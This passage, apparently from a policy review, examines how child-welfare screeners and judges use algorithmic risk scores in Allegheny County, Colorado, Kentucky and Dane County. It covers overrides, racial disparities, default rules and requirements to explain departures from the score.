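Senior screeners generally followed the score less closely than junior ones. Each extra point on the displayed score raised the chance of an investigation by 0.8 percentage points for senior screeners and 1.1 for junior ones. Senior screeners also investigated more reports overall. Supervisors said they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff, which could explain some of the difference.

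The result is somewhat reassuring for the county, but it does not show that a hotline could do without experienced staff. Junior screeners worked in the same room as senior ones, and a supervisor made every final decision. The study also measures only how decisions relate to the two scores, and the authors say they cannot judge which group made better decisions.

### How workers recognise a doubtful score

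The available studies include no interviews with screeners about the fault while it was happening, so nobody knows exactly how they compensated for it. The closest evidence comes from visits to the hotline office in July 2021, when staff were using the tool's second version. Kawakami and colleagues described these visits, and Cheng and colleagues also draw on them.

Screeners often disagreed with the tool because of the details of the allegation. In one report, a mother was allegedly withholding her daughter's prescribed mental-health medicine. The tool applied the low-risk protocol, which recommends no investigation. The screener considered the allegation serious, found an earlier report of the same thing, and recommended an investigation anyway. Another report, with a score of 11, concerned a single mother of four and combined alleged drug use, young children, recent truancy and worrying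 dental problems. The screener recommended an investigation, but said that one or two of these facts alone would not have been enough.

Workers also considered why someone had made a report. They described "retaliation reports", in which people in a dispute repeatedly report each other. In one case the researchers saw, a divorced couple had done this three times, and investigators had substantiated none of the reports. Earlier reports tend to raise a family's score, so a feud can make a child seem to be in more danger than they are. Something similar can happen when an anonymous caller repeats a complaint that the county has just investigated and dismissed.

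The score may also be wrong when a parent named on the report has no contact with the child, because the tool still counts that parent's criminal or medical history. A screener who learns this from the caller can give that history less weight.

An override can make sense even if the score is accurate, because a forecast of removal does not settle whether to investigate. One family, for example, had used public mental-health services more than 50 times and scored 20, the maximum. The screener wanted to turn the report away because the child was already in custody, so a home visit would achieve little.

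Workers can also be wrong about such things. A parent in a bitter divorce may be reporting a real danger, and someone who lives elsewhere may come back. Cheng and colleagues did not follow up the cases they observed, so the interviews show how workers decide a score is wrong but not how often they are right.

Staff often consulted each other about uncertain cases, which probably helped. A worker who overheard a discussion might recognise a caller or remember the family.

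De-Arteaga and colleagues think that a list of the facts behind each score might have exposed the fault, because a screener with the file open would have noticed that the tool had counted no earlier reports. But the list might also have made things worse if screeners had trusted it and stopped opening the file.

### The tool alone compared with staff using it

Before the county introduced the tool, staff already investigated a larger share of reports about Black children than about white children. Cheng and colleagues examined how this gap would have changed if the tool had made the decisions alone. They compared what staff actually did between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a corrected score of 15 or more and no others.

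Relying on the tool alone would have led to investigations of 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff using the tool investigated 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points. The tool's figures assume a threshold of 15, where the screen's "high risk" category began. That threshold produces the second-widest gap of any from 10 to 20, but the gap in staff decisions was narrower than the tool's at every threshold in that range.

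In April 2022 the county told the researchers that the identification numbers for children in their data contained duplicates, and that there was a better way to exclude families with open cases. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis on a new dataset, which had 35,697 entries instead of 51,750. The racial gap became 17.9 points for the tool alone and 7.1 points for staff, so the main result held.

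The later paper by De-Arteaga and colleagues found a similar result with the displayed scores. If the tool had picked as many reports as staff investigated, starting with the highest scores, it would have selected 66% of reports involving Black children and 51% of the others. Staff selected 62% and 53%. The pattern was the same for poverty. The tool would have selected 65% of reports from poorer neighbourhoods and 54% of those from elsewhere, whereas staff selected 58% and 57%.

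Cheng and colleagues attribute the narrower racial gap to workers' broader view of each case and their adjustments for the tool's weaknesses. Some workers said they allowed for racial bias in who gets reported, while others said they paid no attention to race. But the paper's figures suggest a simpler explanation. In the original data, staff were slightly more likely to investigate Black children than white children, both among those with high scores (about 68% versus 65%) and among those with lower scores (about 45% versus 40%). However, high-scoring Black children also had more of the very highest scores.

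The gap narrowed because staff often disagreed with the tool about children of both races. The tool's 20-point gap exists because more Black children have high scores, so anything that weakens the link between the score and the decision will shrink the gap, whether or not the decisions are good. For example, deciding every report by coin toss would remove the gap completely.

Distinguishing good judgment from chance requires knowing whether the decisions were right, and the evidence on that is poor. Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the child was removed from home within two years or reported again within two months, and a decision to turn a report away as accurate if neither happened. In the original paper, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%. With the county's new data, staff did better, at 50.4% compared with 48.4% for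 the tool. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate.

Better data would not fully solve the problem, because the decision affects the outcome. If staff turn away a report that the tool's score would have sent to investigation, removal becomes less likely, and the tool's recommendation is then more likely to count as a mistake. These measures also test workers on a forecast they were not trying to make, since they were mainly judging immediate safety.

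### Decisions before and after the tool

Rittenhouse and colleagues used reports from 2010 to 2020 to study whether introducing the tool changed the racial gap in investigations. Before the tool, reports involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving white children. Among reports with the same risk score, calculated afterwards, the gap was still 6 points.

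After the tool arrived, the overall gap narrowed by 3.3 points, mainly among high-risk reports. The gap in removals from home within three months also narrowed, by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. The removal result could be checked against reports that the county must investigate by law, where the score plays no part in screening. Workers also varied less in how they treated Black and white families.

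They correctly note that the county never meant the tool to make decisions alone, and so call the comparison by Cheng and colleagues "purely theoretical". The comparison still helps show what staff contribute. Both findings can be right, as an invented example shows. Suppose people report 100 Black children and 100 white children, and 60 of the Black children and 40 of the white children have high scores.

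Before the tool, staff investigate 60% of Black children and 50% of white children with high scores, and 40% of Black children and 35% of white children with low scores. With the tool, they investigate 70% of high scorers and 25% of low scorers of either race. If staff always followed the tool, they would investigate every high scorer and nobody else.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
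|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 52 | 41 | 11 |
| Staff with the tool | 52 | 43 | 9 |
| The tool alone | 60 | 40 | 20 |

Introducing the tool narrowed the racial gap from 11 to 9 because staff became more consistent. But the tool alone would have widened the gap to 20, because more Black children have high scores.

The evidence that the tool narrowed the gap in practice is less consistent than the evidence that the tool alone would have widened it. Cheng and colleagues originally reported that the gap fell from 11.3 to 9 points after the tool was introduced, but they warn that other changes at the time could explain the fall. In the corrected data from Stapleton and colleagues, the gap fell only from 7.8 to 7.1 points. The later paper by De-Arteaga and colleagues found a gap of about 9 points both before and after. The data in these studies end in 2017 or 2018, whereas Rittenhouse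 and colleagues include the later default rules, which may have had a larger effect. The studies also differ in which reports they exclude and whether they count children or reports.

Cheng and Chouldechova found that the scoring fault in the early years made displayed scores too high more often for white children than for Black children. At the same displayed score, reports about Black children were 3.5 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. This difference almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether the score was too low or too high. Staff had been compensating for errors that affected the two groups differently, which can look like bias when only displayed scores are compared.

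After the fix, from February to December 2019, a 5.5-point difference at the same score again shrank to almost nothing when the researchers adjusted for the allegations and other details of the report. Such an adjustment can explain a gap, but it can also hide bias if people report families unfairly. One screener told Cheng and colleagues about a 15-year-old boy who had not been to the dentist for five years and needed nine root canals. The dentist knew this but had not reported it, and the screener believed that was because the boy was white.

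## Child-protection teams given a score as advice

Allegheny County introduced its risk score and its default rule together, so researchers cannot use its records to isolate the effect of the score. Two counties in Colorado gave teams of child-protection workers a similar score only as advice. Researchers in one county tracked what happened to the children, and researchers in the other transcribed what the teams said.

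### How the two counties used the score

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) report a randomised trial in one of Colorado's largest counties, which they do not name. Three or four teams meet there each weekday morning to decide which new reports to investigate. Each team has about five members, including at least one supervisor. After someone read a report aloud, a team member, usually the supervisor, looked up its score. The team then talked until everyone agreed on what to do. Managers encouraged teams to check the score, but nobody had to, and no rule tied the decision to it.

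The other study took place in Douglas County, a wealthy suburb of Denver that began using its tool in February 2019. Teams there have at least one supervisor and two caseworkers. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019), a report by the tool's developers, describes a four-week trial of when to show teams the score. Showing it first might save time and stop workers from looking only for evidence that fitted their first impression. But staff worried that a team that saw a high score at the start would investigate without further thought. The county decided that teams should reach a decision before seeing the score and could then change it.

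Douglas County told its staff that they could turn away a report with a high score and investigate one with a low score. But it planned for managers to review high-scoring reports that teams wanted to turn away, so staff may have felt some pressure to agree with the score.

The same research centre built the two Colorado tools and Allegheny County's. All three score children from 1 to 20 by their risk of removal from home within two years. The Colorado tools rely on records of a family's past contact with public services and, unlike Allegheny's current version, do not use the new allegation. Like Allegheny, both Colorado counties withheld the score from the caseworkers who investigated.

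### The field experiment

The trial in the unnamed county ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. A computer randomly assigned each household to have its scores shown or hidden when a team looked it up, and households kept their assignment if someone reported them again. Teams wrote down the score for 73% of the children whose scores they could see. Grimon and Mills compared everyone in the two groups, whether or not a team had looked them up.

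They measured harm with statewide hospital records. They started counting visits 30 days after the report because an investigation can itself lead to medical visits. They had chosen six kinds of visit in advance as possible signs of abuse or neglect. In the table, the p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

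| Type of hospital visit | Visits per child without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency-room visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Drug or alcohol exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

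All six estimates point to less harm, but none meets the usual threshold for statistical significance on its own. The best-known result, a 21% fall in injuries, has a 90% confidence interval of about 2% to 39%. When Grimon and Mills combined the six measures into one index, harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), about a ninth of the gap between children who went into foster care during the trial and those who did not. They had not specified in advance how they would combine the measures, but several other methods gave similar results, with p-values from 0.045 to 0.10.

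Hospital visits are an indirect measure, since children also get hurt by accident. Visits with a diagnosis of maltreatment are more direct evidence, but they were too rare to show whether the score made a difference. The trial also found no clear change in repeat reports or removals from home, though it was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

The random assignment had some faults. A software error overwrote the assignment of 238 children, whom Grimon and Mills excluded. Another 80 children moved from the control group to the group with scores during the trial. Even if none of those 80 had gone to hospital with any of the six problems, the estimated fall in the index would still be 0.041 standard deviations, but the p-value would rise to 0.10.

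### Rare, extreme harm

The largest effect was on how many children were among the 1% with the most harm on the index. About 1.5% of the control group were in this top 1%, compared with about 0.6% of the children whose scores the teams could see. This is a 60% reduction (p = 0.004), rounded up to two thirds in the paper's conclusion.

The percentages represent very few children. One per cent of the sample is about 47 children, roughly 31 in the control group and 16 in the other group. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference. But Grimon and Mills had not planned this comparison before the trial, and they could have chosen a cutoff of 2% or 5% instead. The result needs repeating in a larger trial before an agency relies on the size of the difference.

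Their cost-benefit calculation already relies on it. They assume that the tool spared about 20 children from maltreatment and saved the government at least $1.25 million, at a cost of about $280,000 over two years. On these figures, the tool would lose money only if more than about three quarters of the fall in extreme harm was due to chance.

### Racial disparities among low-scoring children

Without the score, teams were much more likely to investigate Black children with below-median risk than other children in the same range. The gap is 60 percentage points in the paper's text but 43 in its regression table. When teams could see the score, the gap in the regression shrank to about 2 points.

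This may be a real effect, but the sample included only 170 Black children, and the smallest group in the comparison had 23. The estimate is also smaller and not statistically significant when Grimon and Mills use the full 1-to-20 score, as they had planned, instead of dividing children at the median. The same is true when they add information about race from hospital records.

They also estimated that the score narrowed the gaps on the harm index for Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children by 55% to 82%, but none of these changes is statistically significant. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant result for the four groups together, but a problem with a software command had caused it.

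### Better choices without higher agreement

Any improvement in outcomes did not come from teams following the score. Teams investigated about 30% of children whether or not they saw the score, and seeing a high score did not make them more likely to investigate. In both cases, they were about as likely to investigate high-scoring children as low-scoring ones.

There are good reasons for this even if the score is useful. Colorado law requires an investigation for some allegations, whatever the family's history, and forbids one for others. Among children with the highest score, 30% had already been through an investigation in the previous year, so another might not have helped them despite their high risk.

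Grimon and Mills argue that teams with the score chose better among children with similar scores. Random assignment made the two groups of families alike at the start. If the children whom teams turned away in one group later came to less harm, the teams in that group had probably been better at recognising who was safe. Harm among these children was 0.06 standard deviations lower when teams had the score, though the p-value was between 0.05 and 0.10. Caseworkers also found injuries on about 11% of the children they investigated when teams had the score, compared with 6% when teams did not.

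The researchers attribute the benefits to a change in what teams paid attention to. By summarising a family's long history, the score may have left workers more time to consider what was new in the report. The teams' notes partly support this. With the score, the share of notes that mentioned siblings or custody rose from 59% to 63%, and the share with words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate" rose from 65% to 69%. The benefits were also concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

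The evidence that teams chose better is stronger than the evidence for why they did. The changes in the notes are small, and the researchers picked the words themselves after considering how the tool might affect a discussion. They also cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded teams to think about family history. Testing that would require showing some teams a reminder without a score.

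### Teams with the score compared with the score alone

The law prevented Grimon and Mills from letting the score decide real cases, so they estimated what would have happened if it had. They ranked children in the control group by score and supposed that the county had investigated the top 30%, the same share that the teams investigated. Where this hypothetical decision matched the team's, they used the child's actual outcome.

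Where the score and the team disagreed, the researchers had to make assumptions. If the team had investigated a child who would not have been investigated based on the score, the researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation. This favours the score, because missing a child never counts against it. If the team had turned away a child who would have been investigated based on the score, the researchers reduced that child's harm by an assumed benefit of investigation and repeated the calculation for a range of benefits.

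Teams with the score did slightly better than the score alone for any benefit up to one standard deviation, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the abstract goes too far in concluding that people with the tool "would outperform" automation. Still, the estimate leans heavily towards the score, so matching it counts in the teams' favour. The score alone would also have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children, without clearly improving their health.

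### What teams in Douglas County said about the score

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) draws on transcripts of 41 team meetings in Douglas County, covering 207 reports. The county had recently introduced the risk-score tool and randomly assigned some teams to use it. Teams spent about 12 minutes on each report, and most reports were ambiguous. For example, the caller might not know important details, or the parents might be in the middle of a divorce.

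Teams found scores in the middle of the range unhelpful. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called such scores useless. Staff in Allegheny County felt much the same. The screen also showed the chance of removal at each score, from less than 5% for scores below 9 to 35% for a score of 20, but the teams never discussed these percentages.

Very high and very low scores got more attention. If the score supported the team's decision, workers said it made sense and went on to the next report. Eiermann and colleagues found no case of anyone questioning a score that matched their decision. This is a weakness of showing the score last, because a team that has made a mistake may take a matching score as confirmation, even though the score is calculated without any information about the allegation.

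When workers disagreed with the score, they usually looked for faults in the tool. They said it relied too much on the past, so a family with a long record would score high even if the new report was minor. They suspected it gave too much weight to particular problems, especially parents' drinking. They also pointed to things it could not take into account, such as whether the caller was trustworthy or the family was already getting help.

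One team discussed a report that a boy's family was neglecting him and supervising him poorly. The team decided not to investigate, then saw a score of 19. A caseworker defended the decision by pointing out that nothing in the report suggested the boy was going hungry, that he had soap, even if only in small pieces, and that he had eventually got home from school. The caseworker thought the score was too high because it missed these nuances, and the team kept its decision.

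The caseworker may have been right that the report did not justify an investigation. But the caseworker's points could not explain the score of 19, which was based on the family's records, not the report. The team needed to know what in those records had put the boy near the top of the scale, and whether it still mattered. The screen did not show the reasons for the score, so workers guessed. Some wrongly assumed that the tool counted parents' criminal records.

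Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had planned to turn away a report of physical abuse because important information was missing. After seeing a score of 16, a worker argued that they could not rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a child who might have been sexually abused already had an open case, so the team saw no need for a new one. A worker was uneasy about the score of 20, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the open case and proposed a joint investigation. Only some of the 207 reports came with a score, so the rate of changed decisions is higher than two in 207, but it is still low.

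There was little sign that workers were forced to rely on the score. One team worried that a supervisor might reverse its decision because of the score, but workers generally felt free to disagree with it. They also did not seem to see the tool as a threat. They knew researchers were recording them, which may have affected what they said.

### Why advice had different effects

Eiermann and colleagues also checked whether teams in Douglas County investigated more often when scores were higher, and found no relationship (p = 0.72). They take this as further evidence that the scores rarely changed decisions. But Grimon and Mills also found no relationship in a county where the score apparently did change which children teams investigated, so the lack of a relationship cannot show that a team ignored the score. The transcripts are better evidence because they record what the team had decided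 before it saw the score.

The timing of the score may explain much of the difference between the counties. In the unnamed county, teams saw the score before they discussed the case, so it could influence the discussion. In Douglas County, teams saw it after they had made up their minds, so it mostly gave them something to agree with or argue against. If a score helps mainly by directing attention, showing it at the end loses most of the benefit. Nobody has tested this directly, and the counties also differed in their families, staff and experience with the tool.

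The studies also measured different things. Eiermann and colleagues did not follow the children, so they could not have detected a small improvement in the choice of cases to investigate. The wider trial in Douglas County found that teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports. But the pandemic disrupted the trial, and Grimon and Mills note that it was too small to detect effects on children.

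Other studies of advisory scores have had mixed results. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) report a randomised trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. Supervisors who received a score arranged more services and foster-care placements for the highest-risk children, and later reports of maltreatment fell. These supervisors acted more in line with the score, although they kept their discretion.

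Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States where a technical limit prevented afternoon teams from seeing the score that morning teams could see. Access to the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk reports but did not change how many higher-risk reports they investigated, and the effect faded over time. Grimon and Mills followed teams for only 17 months and could not tell whether the benefits would last.

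### Why neither study tests a default rule

Both Colorado studies compared teams with and without a score, in counties that had no default rule. They show that a score can improve decisions without such a rule, but not whether adding one would help or harm. Comparing their results with Allegheny County's would not answer this, because a screener and a supervisor make the decision there instead of a team, and the score includes the allegation. Neither study measured workers' trust in the tool over time, so they also don't show whether Allegheny's rule reduced trust.

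Grimon and Mills come closest to showing whether a mandatory rule would work better than advice. They looked at children who scored 20 but whom teams had turned away, since a mandatory rule would have sent these children to investigation. The children's later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score, but only 0.1 above when they could (p = 0.070 for the difference). On these figures, a rule might have helped teams that had no score, but teams that used the score freely had already found most of the children whom the rule would have caught.

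However, the calculation assumes that teams would discuss cases the same way under a rule, and they might not. If an investigation is the default for every child who scores 20, a team has less reason to spend 15 minutes on what has changed in the family, and that discussion may have produced the benefit. But a rule could also save time on clear cases and leave more for difficult ones. To find out, a county would have to show every team the score and apply the default to a random half of the high-scoring families.

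## Judges, pretrial risk scores and the duty to explain a departure

Kentucky's courts came close to testing what happens when a government adds a default rule to a score that officials already have, which the Colorado studies could not show. The state had been scoring people awaiting trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*, and in June 2011 a new law specified what judges were to do with low and moderate scores.

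### The decision before trial

After an arrest, a judge decides whether and on what terms the defendant may leave jail before trial. The judge can accept a promise to return to court, or an unsecured bond, which the defendant owes only if they fail to return. The judge can also set money bail, which the defendant must pay before leaving, or refuse release. Defendants who cannot afford bail stay in jail even though no court has convicted them.

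*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how judges in Kentucky set bail. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival at the jail, a court employee called a pretrial officer phones a judge and describes the defendant and the alleged offence. The judge decides within a few minutes. The legal aim is to set the lowest bail that will bring the defendant back to court and keep the public safe.

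A pretrial score estimates the risk that a released defendant will miss a court date or be rearrested. Kentucky's tool at the time was a checklist that added points for factors such as earlier missed court dates, a pending case or a serious charge. A total of 0 to 5 was low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high, and judges heard the level but not the points.

Pretrial risk tools are moderately good at ranking people by risk. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, cites an analysis of six such tools. They put pairs of defendants in the right order between 64% and 73% of the time, while Allegheny County's tool does so for pairs of children about 76% of the time.

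### What the 2011 law required

The Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011) said that the court "shall order" release without money up front for low-risk defendants. The same rule applied to moderate-risk defendants, but the judge also had to consider conditions such as drug testing or an electronic tag. The law contained no presumption about high-risk defendants.

This was a large change. In Albright's data, 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but before the law judges released only 32% of all defendants without money bail. To match that rate, legislators would have had to end the presumption at 4 points instead of 14.

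The original statute required judges to consider whether a defendant might flee, miss trial or endanger the public, but it did not mention the scoring tool. According to Albright, the risk level nevertheless went from an optional to a compulsory part of the phone call in June 2011. The legislature later added the tool to the law, and the Kentucky Revised Statutes of January 2025 still contained both the duty to consider the score and the presumption of release.

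A Kentucky judge departing from the presumption had to give a reason, but a few spoken words to the pretrial officer, such as "flight risk", were enough. Allegheny County, by contrast, requires a written justification. Kentucky judges could also avoid the presumption, because the statute applied it to a defendant who "poses low risk" and the court decided whether that was true. A judge who heard a low score and still considered the defendant dangerous could set money bail without openly defying the law.

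### Separating the recommendation from the score

Albright studied about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, a period when Kentucky did not change how it calculated the score. High-risk defendants served as a comparison group because the law recommended nothing for them. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the share released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from a baseline of 31%. It hardly changed for high-risk defendants.

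Albright also compared defendants near the cutoff, who got the recommendation with 13 points but not with 14. After the law, scoring just below the cutoff raised the chance of release without money bail by 12.7 percentage points. Before the law, it had already raised that chance by 6.5 percentage points, partly because "moderate" sounds better than "high". Albright estimates that the recommendation added the remaining 6.2 percentage points for these borderline defendants, only 16% of whom would otherwise have avoided money bail.

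Some judges did not hear the risk level until the law made it compulsory, so the score itself could have caused part of the change. Albright estimates that judges had already used the level in about 80% of cases, and that after allowing for this, the recommendation raised release without money bail by 30% to 40% for borderline defendants. Release without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points among people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges could see without a score that these people were low risk, so the recommendation must have affected something other than the judges' forecasts.

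Albright's explanation is that it changed how much blame a judge could expect. In a simplified version of the model, a judge sets money bail when

*p* × *M* > *q* × *D*

where *p* is the chance that the defendant will reoffend or miss court if released without money bail, *M* is the damage to the judge's reputation if that happens, *q* is the chance that money bail will keep the defendant in jail, and *D* is the cost to the judge of jailing someone. Suppose *q* × *D* is 1 and *M* is 10. The judge then sets money bail for anyone whose risk is above 10%. If a recommendation from the legislature halves the blame, *M* falls to 5 and the judge tolerates a risk of up to 20%. The judge's forecast has not changed.

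The results are consistent with this model, but also with the simpler explanation that some judges released more people because the statute said "shall". Albright's direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. In New York City, for example, judges often announced in court that they were releasing someone only because the law forced them to. The study also has less than three months of data from before the law, because the scoring method had changed in March 2011.

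### How the presumption faded

The increase did not last. A 2018 evaluation by Megan Stevenson, a law professor, compared Kentucky before and after the reform. The Intercept (2020) reports that in the first months the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, close to Albright's figure. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. Stevenson told the outlet that judges "were going back to their prior ways."

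In a policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) put the rise in pretrial release at only 4 percentage points. It would have been 37 points if judges had always followed the presumption. The rise is smaller than the change in bail partly because many defendants who are given money bail pay it and would have been released anyway.

The median Kentucky judge overrode the presumption about two-thirds of the time. Before the presumption existed, judges in Albright's data set money bail for 69% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. The two figures come from different samples, but they suggest that a typical judge decided much as judges had before the reform.

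This happened without a repeal of the presumption. Each departure was lawful and took a few seconds, and a judge who began giving the same reason in most cases had in effect restored the old rule. Experience may also have pushed judges in that direction. Judges will probably hear about it if they follow the recommendation and release someone who then commits a crime, but they never find out when someone they jailed would have come back to court. Over several years, the recommendation would seem to fail more often than the judge's own caution, even if it was the better guide. This would be a form of algorithm aversion, though the evaluations do not show that it caused the decline. Kentucky's scoring method also stayed the same only until June 2013, so later changes to the tool may have contributed.

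The 2011 law was about 150 pages long and made many other changes, including to which minor offences led to arrest. Albright dropped cases affected by the new arrest rules. A simple before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of everything that changed, which is another reason to be cautious about the exact size of the decline.

### Who got the benefit

Albright found that judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same calculated risk. An earlier version, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019), covered 192,758 defendants and 563 judges. It also found that judges in whiter counties responded more to the new law.

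The county pattern can widen a racial gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose judges in a mostly white county follow the recommendation 60% of the time, and judges in a county with many more Black residents follow it 30% of the time. Across the two counties, white defendants will benefit more. Getting judges in the second county to follow the recommendation as often as those in the first would fix this, but training individual judges about prejudice would not.

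Where someone was arrested continued to matter. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* reports that nearly 60% of cases in the state were subject to money bail, with large differences between counties. Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* found that judges in Virginia also varied widely in how they used risk scores when sentencing, and disagreed about whether they should use them at all.

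### The randomised trial in Dane County

Kentucky's figures show how judges responded to a recommendation, but not whether the score improved their decisions. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested this and was the first field experiment to randomise whether judges received a risk score. It covered 1,891 cases and used the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points for nine factors and recommends whether to require cash bail.

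Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise the results, which Kosuke Imai, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues published in 2023 and 2025. Judges who received the assessment followed its recommendation 70% of the time. But there was no significant difference between decisions made with and without the assessment in how often judges were too lenient with people who reoffended or too harsh with people who would not have. This was true for men and women and across racial groups.

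The trial was large enough to rule out a large effect but not a modest one. The main outcomes occurred in about 30% of cases. If the two groups were roughly equal in size, a simple comparison of rates would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 4 percentage points, and the trial would probably have missed a true difference of less than about 6 points. It could easily have missed a change as small as the 4-point rise in Kentucky's release rate.

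The researchers also compared the tool's recommendations with the decisions of judges who had no score. The tool made more mistakes, mostly by recommending cash bail for people who did not need it. The 30% of cases in which this court's judges disagreed with the tool may therefore have included some valuable corrections.

This result does not apply to every tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation in which a more advanced model, trained on other courts' records, could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the jailed population by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The judges in those courts gave too much weight to the current charge, so they were too lenient with high-risk people facing minor charges and too harsh with low-risk people facing serious ones.

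### What a null result can hide

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had "at most modest effects" on judges, and that this should calm fears of automation bias. They cite the Dane County result, the high rate of overrides, and evidence from Virginia that scores influenced sentencing less over time.

The evidence that the effects are small is mixed. The review calls the average reduction in incarceration across 22 earlier studies small, but the odds ratio was 0.63, which would cut a 50% incarceration rate to about 39%. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, which is a better reason to doubt that figure.

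Automation bias may be common even if the average effect of risk scores is close to zero. Suppose judges deciding alone make 300 mistakes in 1,000 cases. When they see a score, they change their minds in 80 cases, correcting 40 mistakes and making 40 new ones. They still make 300 mistakes, so an experiment would find no average effect. But 40 people are worse off because a judge trusted a wrong score, and if their case files contained clear evidence against the score, all 40 decisions are instances of automation bias.

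A null result could also mean that judges ignore the score, or that it adds nothing to what they already know. The judge usually has the defendant's record, and a tool that counts earlier convictions and missed court dates may only confirm an obvious impression. These explanations would produce different patterns in the data.

| Explanation | How often decisions match the score | What happens when a judge sees the score |
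|---|---|---|
| Judges ignore the score | Equally often whether or not they see it | Decisions stay the same, even when the score contradicts them |
| The score repeats what judges know | Very often, whether or not they see it | Decisions stay the same, because the score rarely contradicts them |
| Good and bad reliance cancel out | More often when they see it | Some decisions improve and others get worse |

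The 70% agreement rate in Dane County therefore means little unless it is compared with the rate among judges who did not see the score. A court could learn more by having judges record a provisional decision, then showing them the score and recording the final one. Researchers would also need to know whether each change was an improvement, which is difficult because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Where courts assign cases to judges at random, researchers can partly answer this by looking at similar defendants whom more lenient judges released.

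Averages also hide differences between judges. In research on 62 judges that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, some did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which poorly predicted whether someone would cause trouble. An average across both groups could show no effect even though the judges who did worse needed to override the tool less.

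The review is right that judges do not simply follow risk scores. But frequent overrides cannot rule out automation bias in the cases where judges agree with the score, and the scores' declining influence at sentencing may mean only that judges stopped looking at them. The findings are also of limited use for understanding officials under tighter rules. Kentucky judges could depart from the presumption with two words, so their frequent departures are weak evidence about how a call screener who needs a supervisor's permission would act.

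### Whom judges and screeners answer to

A call screener in Allegheny County is a salaried employee whose decisions few people outside the agency see, so the consequences the screener faces for an override come from inside the agency. A judge has no manager counting overrides, but an elected judge answers to voters, and a serious crime by a single released defendant can dominate the next campaign.

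So overriding a score is much more dangerous for a judge who releases someone rated high risk than for one who jails someone rated low risk, because a person in jail cannot commit the crime that would prove the judge wrong. Albright gives the example of Milwaukee's district attorney, who faced calls for removal after a man freed on low bail killed someone. Critics complained that the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment.

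Allegheny's default for high-risk cases was to investigate, which a screener worried about missing an abused child would also choose, whereas Kentucky's presumption was for release, the choice more likely to get a judge into trouble. This difference may help explain why supervisors in Allegheny overrode their "mandatory" rule 39% of the time while the median Kentucky judge overrode the presumption about two-thirds of the time, although the two settings differ in many other ways.

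Judges may also use scores selectively to protect themselves. In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2025) studied how criminal court judges' concerns about their legitimacy affect their use of pretrial scores. Judges often deferred to the score when they thought a charge had more to do with poverty or addiction than with public safety, because they saw little risk to their reputation if the decision turned out badly. This differs from both automation bias and enforced reliance, since the judges had thought about the score and nobody was pressing them to follow it.

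### Requiring written reasons

A duty to explain a departure could open a judge's reasons to challenge. A defence lawyer can answer a claim that the defendant has no local address, and a higher court can check it, but neither can do much with "flight risk" spoken over the phone. Written reasons would also let researchers see which facts judges relied on and whether those facts predicted anything.

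Kentucky's legislators knew they could require judges to give written reasons, because the 2011 law did so elsewhere. Defendants who could not pay bail earned a $100 credit for each day in jail, and a judge who refused to release someone whose credit covered the bail had to explain why in a written order. A separate section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes (2011) presumed release, whatever the score, for people facing certain drug charges that would probably lead to probation, and a judge who refused also had to record the reasons. But the law did not require a written order when a judge set money bail for an ordinary defendant with a low score.

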